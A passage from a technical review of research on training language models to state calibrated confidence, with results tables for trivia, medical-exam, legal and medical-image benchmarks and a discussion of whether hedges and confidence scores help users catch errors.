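Only the first-person hedges, not the impersonal ones, produced a significant improvement over unhedged answers. People who had no AI still did best. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its unhedged answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for those without it.

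The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was right. Participants' accuracy improved anyway, probably because seeing hedges made them more cautious in general. In the first-person group, participants got about 74% of questions right when the AI's answer had no hedge and 76% when it did. Both figures are well above the 63.9% for the group that never saw a hedge, although the comparison is rough because the estimates come from separate statistical models.

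General caution helps when an AI is wrong half the time, but when the AI is right 95% of the time, the same caution could lead people to reject more good answers than bad ones. The first-person hedges also made participants less willing to use the system again. Neither experiment combined a model tuned to hedge faithfully with the chance to check its answers, so the benefit of doing both remains untested.

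More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions with different displays of an AI's confidence. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing a score for each step of its reasoning made them less confident in their own answers, but less likely to check other sources. No display reliably improved accuracy. This study tested visual displays rather than hedges, and all of these studies used set questions. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, people in ordinary conversations meet such cues in a mixed environment that controlled experiments don't reproduce.

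### Why a disclaimer on every answer isn't enough

Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. It may remind a new user to be careful, but it can't help anyone decide which answer to check. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{warning})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{warning})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

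If the warning appears on every answer, the last fraction is 1, so the warning doesn't change the odds that this answer is right. This is true even if the warning is accurate, such as "about 80% of these answers are right".

Suppose instead that a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and hedges 16 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
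| Hedged | 16 | 14 | 53% |
| Not hedged | 64 | 6 | 91% |

A reader who checks only the 30 hedged answers will find 14 of the 20 errors. Finding as many at random would take about 70 checks. The hedges reduce the checking only because most answers don't have one.

Plain statements in the SFT data therefore matter as much as hedged ones. FUT includes them by calling an answer "certain" when nearly all the model's samples agree. But the tuned OLMo model used that word in fewer than 2% of its PopQA answers. Among the answers that tuning made less faithful, the largest losses were on questions the model answered consistently, where its hedge expressed more doubt than the agreement among its samples warranted.

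## Training confidence statements on right and wrong answers

If a model says in every sample that a hospital opened in 1908, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning will label that answer "certain", even if the hospital opened in 1911. Other methods first grade at least some answers as right or wrong, so that the stated confidence depends on how often answers of that kind are right.

### Accuracy on each type of question

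Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced this approach in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on arithmetic questions, which software can generate and grade in any quantity. Each training example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence such as "61%".

Lin and colleagues divided arithmetic into narrow sub-tasks by operation, number of digits and number format, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on each. They used that accuracy as the target confidence for every example in the sub-task. If GPT-3 solved 19% of one kind of subtraction problem, all its answers to that kind were labeled "19%", including the right ones. They acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because GPT-3 does poorly on most two-digit multiplication. *ConfTuner* (2025) calls this kind of shared label unrealistic, since questions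 within a category differ in difficulty.

The training set had about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction. One test set used multiplication and division. The other had questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. These are the Brier scores, multiplied by 100, so lower is better:

| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
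| Percentages stated after fine-tuning | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Token probability of the answer, no fine-tuning | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| The same confidence for every answer | 34.1 | 15.3 |

Fine-tuning worked well on the first test, but on the second it did no better than giving every answer the same confidence. The model was underconfident on the questions with several right answers, where GPT-3's median accuracy was 65%, compared with 21% on the training questions. It had partly learned how often it was right in training and carried that level of confidence over to an easier test.

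Putting fifty examples in GPT-3's prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning it, so the model probably already had some internal signal of whether its answers were right and mainly needed to learn how to report it.

### Learning from a thousand graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, graded each answer separately. The training input was a question with the model's answer, and the target was one of two tokens, meaning "yes, this is correct" or "no". They used the probability of the "yes" token as the confidence.

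Yes-or-no labels can teach a model to give probabilities, because the SFT loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies in its training data. If the model can't tell a group of answers apart and 70% of them are right, training pushes its probability of "yes" toward 70% for each one. These probabilities are more useful when the model can divide answers into finer groups. A model that recognizes only the topic will give every answer on that topic the same confidence.

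The team trained base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on about 20,000 graded answers from a mix of public tests. About 1,000 answers were enough to beat simpler methods, and adding more helped less after about 5,000. Training a small classifier on the model's frozen internal state worked less well, especially on open-ended questions. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 29.9% to 10.8%.

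This procedure produces a separate estimator, so the answers still contain no hedges. An app would have to run the estimator after each answer and display the result. In a preliminary study with 181 people, participants relied more on answers when the estimator gave them high confidence, and they generally ignored randomly generated scores. The estimator's scores helped the weakest participants more than they raised average accuracy.

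### From a calibrated score to a training sentence

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, put the confidence into the answer itself. They used two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.0, in both base and instruction-tuned versions:

1. Sample four answers to each training question.
2. Use P(True), the model's own rating of each answer, as a raw score.
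3. Score answers to a separate set of questions in the same way, grade them, and fit a curve that converts raw scores into accuracy.
4. Use the curve to correct the scores of the training answers.
5. Look up a phrase for each corrected score, add it to the answer and fine-tune the model on the result.

The curve comes from isotonic regression, which finds the best fit that never falls as the raw score rises. In an invented case, a developer grades 500 answers, sorted here into groups for simplicity:

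| Raw score | Right answers | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 38 of 100 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 52 of 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 48 of 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 66 of 100 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 88 of 100 | 0.88 |

The 0.7 to 0.8 group did slightly worse than the group below it, so the method pools the two and gives both 0.50.

The model answers the hospital question with 1911 and gives it a raw score of 0.84, which the curve lowers to 0.66. In the phrase table Chaudhry and colleagues used, 0.63 to 0.74 corresponds to "probably", so the training sentence becomes "It opened in 1911, probably." Without the correction, the phrase would have been "likely" or "very good chance". Another sample gives 1908 with a raw score of 0.72. After the same correction, its training sentence becomes "It opened in 1908, chances are about even."

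Nobody needs to grade these two answers, because the correction comes from the 500 graded ones. The training set can therefore include wrong answers, as long as they express suitable doubt. Chaudhry and colleagues found that removing the wrong answers made no significant difference.

The fine-tuned models' phrases were well calibrated on new questions from the same trivia datasets. Calibration was best when the phrase came after the answer, probably because it then couldn't influence the answer. On TruthfulQA, correction didn't make the raw scores reliable enough to use, and the team left that dataset out of training. The correction curve can only rescale scores, so a popular myth and a true fact with the same raw score still have the same score afterward.

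Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, begin with the variation among sampled answers instead of a self-assessment. They convert each answer to a vector and build a matrix of the similarities between answers, scaled so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. The uncertainty score is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i.$$

Entropy isn't a probability, so they use Platt scaling to convert it into an estimated chance of error, $\sigma(AH+B)$. The function $\sigma$ gives a value between 0 and 1, and graded answers determine the constants $A$ and $B$. If $A$ were 2 and $B$ were −2, the results for ten samples would be:

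| Ten sampled answers | Entropy | Estimated chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 12% |
| Six agree, and the other four agree on something unrelated | 0.67 | 34% |
| All unrelated | 2.30 | 93% |

Even ten identical answers get a 12% chance of error, because the graded data include mistakes that the model repeats every time.

The model then learns to read a question and its own answer, reason briefly and state its chance of being wrong. This last stage uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the target, so it isn't a test of SFT. This training cut the ECE of Qwen 2.5 7B from 42.0% to 7.2% on factual questions and from 32.2% to 3.2% on GSM8K, which was not in the training data. Rewarding the model for matching right-or-wrong labels instead gave similar AUROCs but much higher ECEs (15.7% and 33.3%). The calibrated targets therefore mainly brought the model's stated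 confidence closer to its actual accuracy, rather than improving its ability to rank answers by how likely they were to be right.

### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

*Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) is the broadest test of whether SFT on such targets carries over to new subjects. Metacognition here means assessing one's own knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU with up to ten options per question.

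The models learned two tasks:

- **Rating:** answer a question and state a confidence between 0 and 1.
- **Comparison:** read two questions, choose the one it is more likely to answer correctly, then answer both.

The targets for both tasks came from ten sampled answers to each question. Let $s$ be the share that gave the most common answer. The rating target was

$$\hat c=a(s)+\varepsilon,$$

where $a(s)$ is the model's accuracy on all questions with that level of agreement, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction. The noise discourages the model from memorizing a few fixed values. In the paper's example, eight matching answers out of ten on MMLU-Pro might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. The training response would then be "The answer is E and my confidence score is 0.35", give or take the noise. For comparisons, the target was simply the question with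 more agreement.

The answer in each rating example was the model's most common one, whether or not it was right. Accuracy therefore changed little, and better confidence scores can't be a side effect of better answers. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini on new questions from the datasets it trained on:

| | AUROC of stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC of agreement among ten samples |
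|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.79 |

After training, a single stated confidence number separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as ten samples did, and slightly better on TriviaQA. The initial calibration errors look worse than they would on the full datasets because the team had removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed, and these were mostly easier. On GSM8K, the model's most common answer was right 46% of the time in the full dataset but 23% in the reduced test set.

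The team then tested the models on medical questions from MetaMedQA, legal questions from LegalBench, and TruthfulQA. None of these datasets had been part of the training. Each cell gives AUROC and then ECE for the rating task:

| | Before | Trained on rating | Trained on comparison | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.15 |
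| Medical, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.54 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.09 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.05 |
| Legal, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.15 |
| Legal, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 / 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.08 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.71 / 0.03 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.13 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.15 | 0.63 / 0.18 |

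Rating practice improved calibration on medical and legal questions in both models. Discrimination improved significantly on the medical questions, but on the legal ones the gains were statistically significant only when the model had trained on both tasks. Llama's best legal result had an ECE of 0.03, which means its confidence was about right on average. But its AUROC was 0.71, so it would still rate a wrong answer above a right one in about three of every ten such pairs.

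Calibration on TruthfulQA got worse, although the study doesn't mark the change as significant. Both models answered about 80% of these questions correctly, a much higher share than on most of their training data. They may have become underconfident for the same reason as GPT-3 on its easier test.

Comparison training left most confidence ratings about the same, and rating training rarely improved comparisons. One exception was GPT-4.1-mini on pairs of medical questions where it had answered one correctly and one incorrectly. Rating training raised how often it chose the question it had answered correctly from 66% to 74%, while comparison training raised it to 80%. Llama stayed at 55% after rating training and reached 72% after comparison training.

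This is surprising if both tasks draw on the same internal signal of doubt. But SFT trains a model to give particular responses, and comparison examples don't teach it how to turn that signal into a number. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines.

Training on both tasks gave the best ratings overall. Compared with training on rating alone, it raised the combined AUROC on the three unseen datasets from 0.73 to 0.76 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.70 to 0.74 for Llama. Some of this gain may come from more training examples. Training on both tasks also improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons, but not Llama's.

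The variety of subjects in the training questions also mattered. After training to rate its confidence on trivia alone, GPT-4.1-mini barely improved at telling right answers from wrong ones on MMLU-Pro, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21% to 6%.

### Hard topics or wrong answers?

A model could do well on many of these tests by learning how often it is right on each topic, even if its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within a topic. Suppose it answers 100 questions about common drugs and gets 90 right, then answers 100 about rare drugs and gets 30 right. It states 90% confidence in every answer about a common drug and 30% in every answer about a rare one. Its ECE is zero, and its AUROC of 0.81 is higher than most of the results above on unseen subjects. But a patient who asks about two rare drugs sees 30% confidence on both answers and can't tell which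 is more likely to be right.

The labels Lin and colleagues used reward this strategy, since every answer in a sub-task has the same target. They tested whether GPT-3 had learned only crude signs of difficulty by training a simple statistical model on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3's Brier score was 5 points better than this model's on multiplication and division, but less than 1 point better on questions with several right answers. This rules out those three features as a full explanation, but not subtler signs of difficulty.

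Kapoor and colleagues tested more directly how much the estimator learns from the question alone. They kept the questions and the right-or-wrong labels but replaced every answer in the training data with an incorrect one, so that only the question could help predict the label. This estimator did about as well as the classifier trained on frozen internal states, but much worse than the estimator trained on the original answers. Much of what the estimator learns therefore comes from the question, though the answer adds a good deal.

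The signal a model gets from a question might reflect whether it knows that particular fact, not just the question's topic. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes "public" features of a question, which any model could use, from private ones, such as whether the model retrieved the fact from memory. If private features matter, a model should predict its own mistakes better than another model can.

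Xiao, Patil and colleagues (*Generalized Correctness Models*, 2025) found little sign that a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. Given only the question, neither model had an advantage in predicting its own results. Given the answer as well, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. Kapoor and colleagues similarly found that Mistral 7B judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did.

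These results are good evidence against a large private signal, but they don't show that models learn only how hard a topic is. Qwen's advantage came from assessing the answer, which is what a reader would want. Models trained on similar web text also tend to lack the same facts, so the facts one model lacks can help predict which ones another lacks.

Comparing a model's confidence in different answers to the same question removes the effect of topic difficulty. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was only about 6 points higher for the correct answer than for another model's wrong answer. When a model had answered wrongly, it stated about as much confidence in its own answer as in the correct one.

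Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, paired a right and a wrong answer to the same trivia question and trained with a loss that requires higher confidence in the right one. A model that bases its confidence only on the question's difficulty would give both answers the same confidence, so it couldn't satisfy this loss. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC rose from 56% to 77% on TriviaQA and from 51% to 69% on MMLU, which it had not trained on. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, it rose only from 51% to 58%.

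However, Seo and colleagues kept only questions for which the model's preferred answer was right, and took the wrong answers from its random samples. The right answer was therefore usually the one the model gave most often. A model could do well in training by giving high confidence to its most frequent answer. Such a model would still be confident in 1908 if it always gave that year for the hospital.

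Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, measured how much trained confidence depends on this kind of consistency. They trained ten models to predict the probability they would give the right option on science, medical and arithmetic questions, and tested them on topics held out of training. On average, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterward. They then compared confidence with consistency, defined for a question with $M$ options as

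$$1-\frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. Suppose a model gives one wrong option 97% and each of the other three options 1%. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.01.

The models' confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on less similar questions it followed consistency, or how often a model gave the same answer. For Qwen3.5 9B on held-out medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, even on the many questions where it almost always chose the same wrong option.

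The objection is therefore partly right. On questions similar to the training data, models seem to learn how well they do on each kind of question. On unfamiliar subjects, they rely on a signal about the individual question, but that signal reflects how settled the answer is, not whether it is true.

Yax and colleagues asked for confidence before the answer, so their models had no written answer to assess. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that confidence stated after answering is usually only slightly better, with the largest gains in mathematics. Waiting may therefore not help much on factual questions. Training a model on more graded answers about a particular drug could teach it to doubt a dose it always gets wrong. But for a drug unlike any in its training data, the model would probably state the wrong dose with high confidence.

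## How well stated confidence holds up on medical and legal questions

Medicine has many exam questions with agreed answers, so researchers can easily check whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. In studies from 2025 and 2026, models were often only slightly less confident when they were wrong. Other tests leave out part of the case, as patients often do, and most models still rarely withheld an answer.

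### Confidence on medical exams

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, took 655 licensing exam questions from five specialties and had GPT-4 reword each one twice. They put all 1,965 versions to twelve models, the newest from 2024, and asked each model to divide 100% among the four options. On average, the models stated 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. These are six of the twelve:

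| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 59.2% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Weaker models tended to be more confident. GPT-4o was underconfident on average, but its confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong. It averaged 5.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, but varied so widely across questions that this gap corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.60, assuming the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

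Models from 2025 were better calibrated. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a dataset drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. Each model answered with an explanation, then rated its certainty from 0 to 100 in response to a new prompt containing the question and its answer.

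| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

A model could get an ECE of 0.06 without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it stated 95% confidence for every answer and got 88.6% right, its ECE would be 0.064, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The study doesn't report AUROC, so we can't rule this out. The second prompt may also have lowered the ECE, because earlier experiments found that models are less confident in an answer when it appears in the user's message than in their own turn.

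Calibration varied more between specialties than between models. The average ECE was 0.041 for skin conditions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that such questions may have more ambiguous answers. Some may also depend on Indian health policy, which a model could easily confuse with another country's. With only 100 questions per specialty, some of the difference is probably noise.

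### Token probabilities tell more than the stated number

A model can contain more information about its errors than its stated confidence shows. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The team queried the models in 2024, requiring an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its letter.

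| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Accuracy above / below the best token-probability cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% / 66% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% / 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% / 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% / 45% |

Token probability was better for all nine models. The team chose the cutoffs using the same questions it tested them on, so they probably look slightly better than they would on new questions. The probabilities would mislead a patient who saw them, since most were above 90% and GPT-4's were typically close to 100%. They are more useful in software that selects answers for a clinician to check.

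How well token probabilities predict errors also depends on which tokens are counted. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven clinical specialties. The models wrote out full answers, and the average probability across all tokens was a poor guide to errors. Most tokens in a long answer are phrasing, which the model can predict whether or not its diagnosis is correct. The token-probability results from Bentegeac and colleagues above use only the probability of the answer letter.

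Sampling ten answers and measuring how much they disagreed worked better. These are the results for two reasoning models on common specialties:

| AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Signs of hesitation in the reasoning | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Disagreement among ten samples | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The signs of hesitation were the length of the reasoning and how many self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" it contained. Testoni and Calixto fitted a simple formula to these three measures on 40% of the questions given to the model and tested it on the rest. The formula needs only one answer per question, and it had the lowest ECE of the methods in this comparison (0.014 and 0.039). If an app hides the reasoning and shows only a firm conclusion, the reader doesn't see this hesitation.

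Results for one specialty didn't reliably carry over to another. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, was the best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones but among the worst calibrated. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B (89% against 85%) but less well calibrated.

### Confidence in legal answers

Stated confidence seems to be no more reliable in law than in medicine. Before Steyvers, Belem and Smyth trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to rate their answers, both models were worse calibrated on legal questions than on medical ones.

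With either model, a right legal answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in only about six out of ten pairs. A lawyer could not use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check. The questions all had fixed answers, so the test did not cover unsettled law or whether a model would invent a case to support its argument.

### When the case is incomplete

An exam question normally contains everything needed to answer it. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a test called MedAbstain by removing something. For each of about 2,000 exam questions, GPT-4.1 mini identified the fact that mattered most to the answer and rewrote the question without it. The team then tested models with and without an extra option to abstain. These results are for questions from AMBOSS, a medical question bank:

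| Model | Accuracy, complete question | Accuracy, key fact removed | Abstained when the key fact was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 60.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 51.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 45.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.4% | 35.9% | 45.4% |

Qwen also abstained on 36.7% of the complete questions, so its high abstention rate isn't a sign of better judgment. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples in the prompt barely changed how often models abstained.

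The prompt may explain some of the failures. It stated that exactly one option was correct and instructed models to make their best effort, which is close to telling them to guess. Guessing also worked fairly often, as GPT-4.1 still got 60% of the incomplete questions right.

Human reviewers looked at 49 of the incomplete questions and decided that an expert would abstain on 38. The Qwen models they checked abstained seven times, and the reviewers agreed with five of those, so the models missed 33 of the 38 cases where they should have abstained. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily, but this is less clear. Abstention was appropriate for 78% of the questions, so seven abstentions chosen at random would be expected to include slightly more than five appropriate ones.

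Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, used 500 MedMCQA questions to test two other kinds of prompt. In one experiment, they left each question intact but added a warning. The strongest version said that the information might not be enough to make a diagnosis with certainty. GPT-5's average confidence fell only from 80.9% to 79.8%, and GPT-4o's from 90.9% to 89.5%.

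It seems too harsh to call this a failure to respond to uncertainty, as the team does, because nothing was actually missing and accuracy did not fall. A model that recognized the question as complete had no reason to lower its confidence. The warnings did reduce GPT-4o-mini's high-confidence wrong answers, from 24.8% of all questions to 16.2%.

In the other experiment, the team replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The figures for Llama 3 8B, one of the five models, are omitted here because they contradict each other.

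| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Chose a wrong answer | Wrong with more than 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 63.2% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 18.6% |

GPT-5 abstained less than the other three models, but it was much less confident in its wrong answers. It gave high confidence for fewer than a quarter of them, compared with about two-thirds for GPT-4o and nearly all for Mistral. Counting only abstentions would make GPT-5 look the worst of the four, but a reader who saw its confidence would have had more warning that an answer might be wrong.

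The replacement option, "insufficient information," also describes the problem poorly, because the patient's details were all still there and only the right answer had been removed. A model that could identify the diagnosis might reasonably pick the closest remaining option instead. "None of the above" would have been a fairer test of whether the model could detect that the right answer was missing.

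### Training a model to notice missing evidence

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, start from the point that incomplete cases differ. Some lack a detail that the model can do without, and others lack the one test that would settle the diagnosis. Their method, SuffiCE, trains a model to tell these apart before it answers:

1. Divide each case into the patient's history, physical examination, imaging and other tests.
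2. Make several versions that contain the history and different combinations of the rest.
3. Sample ten answers to each version and record the share that are right, $\hat p$.
4. Show the model each version and ask it to choose A (answer now) or S (seek more information). Its confidence $c$ is the probability of A relative to S.
5. Fine-tune the model to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\hat p\,\log c - (1-\hat p)\log(1-c).$$

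The loss is smallest when $c$ equals $\hat p$. If seven of the ten answers are right, the effect is much like ordinary SFT on ten copies of the prompt, seven with A as the target and three with S. Nobody has to label any version as sufficient or insufficient.

One test case is a two-day-old boy with green vomit and a swollen abdomen who has not passed stool. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. These are the results for Qwen3.5 9B:

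| Evidence shown | Share of ten answers right | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 40% | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The X-ray shows a blockage, but the biopsy is needed to identify the cause. Before training, the model would have answered from the history alone. After training, an app that required 80% confidence would have waited for the biopsy. With only the history, the trained model was still too confident, stating 50% confidence when it was right 20% of the time.

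Training cut Qwen3.5 9B's Brier score from 0.268 to 0.107 and raised its AUROC from 0.746 to 0.815 on 302 test versions of diagnosis cases based on US licensing exam questions. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence alone lowered the Brier score to 0.134, so much of that improvement came from correcting the overall level of confidence, but rescaling can't account for the higher AUROC.

Incomplete cases were an important part of the training data. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model for the same number of steps on complete cases only, which could still teach it which diagnoses were hard. Its confidence followed changes in the evidence less closely, with a correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.63 for SuffiCE. On real emergency admissions for abdominal disease, the correlation was 0.25 for this copy and 0.39 for SuffiCE.

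Training on medical exam cases only partly improved the model's stated confidence on emergency cases. It ranked them better (AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.746), but its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. A hospital would probably need to recalibrate such a model on its own patients. The method produces a single number, which an app could use to decide when to seek more evidence but not which test to order.

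### Training confidence on medical images

A model can answer questions about X-rays by guessing from the wording of the options. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to lower their confidence when the image or the familiar options no longer helped. They showed each question in four forms, pairing either the real image or a black one with either the original options or new wrong ones. They measured accuracy on each form, $a$, from ten sampled answers.

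The model writes a brief rationale, an answer and then a confidence score, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $c$ is its average confidence, a simplified form of the loss for two versions of a question, $j$ and $k$, is

$$\lambda(c_j-a_j)^2 + (1-\lambda)(c_j-0.5)^2 + \alpha\bigl[(c_j-c_k)-(a_j-a_k)\bigr]^2 + \beta\,\text{KL}.$$

- **Calibration:** the first term moves confidence toward accuracy.
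- **Anchor:** the second pulls confidence toward 50%, to keep it from collapsing to 0 or 1.
- **Alignment:** the third compares two versions of a question. If the model is right 90% of the time with the image and 30% without it, confidence should fall by 60 points.
- **Answer protection:** the KL term penalizes changes to the model's original predictions for the rationale and answer.

The team trained on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA and tested on new questions from that set and two others. Each cell gives the figure before and after training:

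| Test | MedGemma 4B: ECE | MedGemma 4B: AUROC | Qwen2-VL 7B: ECE | Qwen2-VL 7B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (trained on) | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.63 → 0.93 | 0.381 → 0.136 | 0.57 → 0.88 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.53 → 0.64 | 0.504 → 0.058 | 0.52 → 0.70 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.790 → 0.314 | 0.50 → 0.49 |

Averaged over the three tests, expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 63% for MedGemma and 70% for Qwen2-VL. Accuracy on the two unfamiliar tests changed by less than one percentage point. Without the KL term, MedGemma's accuracy on PMC-VQA fell by 15 points, so training confidence alone can make answers less accurate.

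The anchor may explain why MedGemma's calibration got worse on the set it trained on. Taken by themselves, the first two terms are smallest at

$$c = \lambda a + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}.$$

For MedGemma, the team set $\lambda$ to 0.2, which gives a confidence of 60% for a question the model always gets right and 40% for one it always gets wrong. The alignment term counteracts this narrowing, but confidence is probably still pulled somewhat toward 50%. That would help on PMC-VQA, where the model is right 46% of the time, and hurt on OmniMedVQA, where it is right 80% of the time.

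On MedXpertQA, which needs several steps of clinical reasoning, both models learned to be less confident in general, but their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, as measured by AUROC.

Senoglu and colleagues also simulated a clinic in which a clinician reviews every low-confidence answer, and found that their method caught a larger share of errors than the alternatives. Some of this advantage arises because a model with lower confidence has more of its answers reviewed, whether they are right or wrong. On MedXpertQA, abstaining would withhold right answers at about the same rate as wrong ones. MedGemma got 23% of these questions right, so about two of every ten answers it withheld would be correct.

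### Medical training doesn't teach doubt by itself

All this training used targets that depended on how often the model was right. Ordinary medical fine-tuning uses questions paired with good answers, which can teach the model facts and exam technique without giving it any information about its own errors.

In tests by Omar and colleagues, OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical version of Llama 3 70B, was four points less accurate than Llama 3 70B but stated far more confidence. When it was wrong, its stated confidence was 78%, compared with 54% for the general model. The general model was also six points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, a gap OpenBioLLM did not have. OpenBioLLM's training used preference data as well as example answers, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from SFT.

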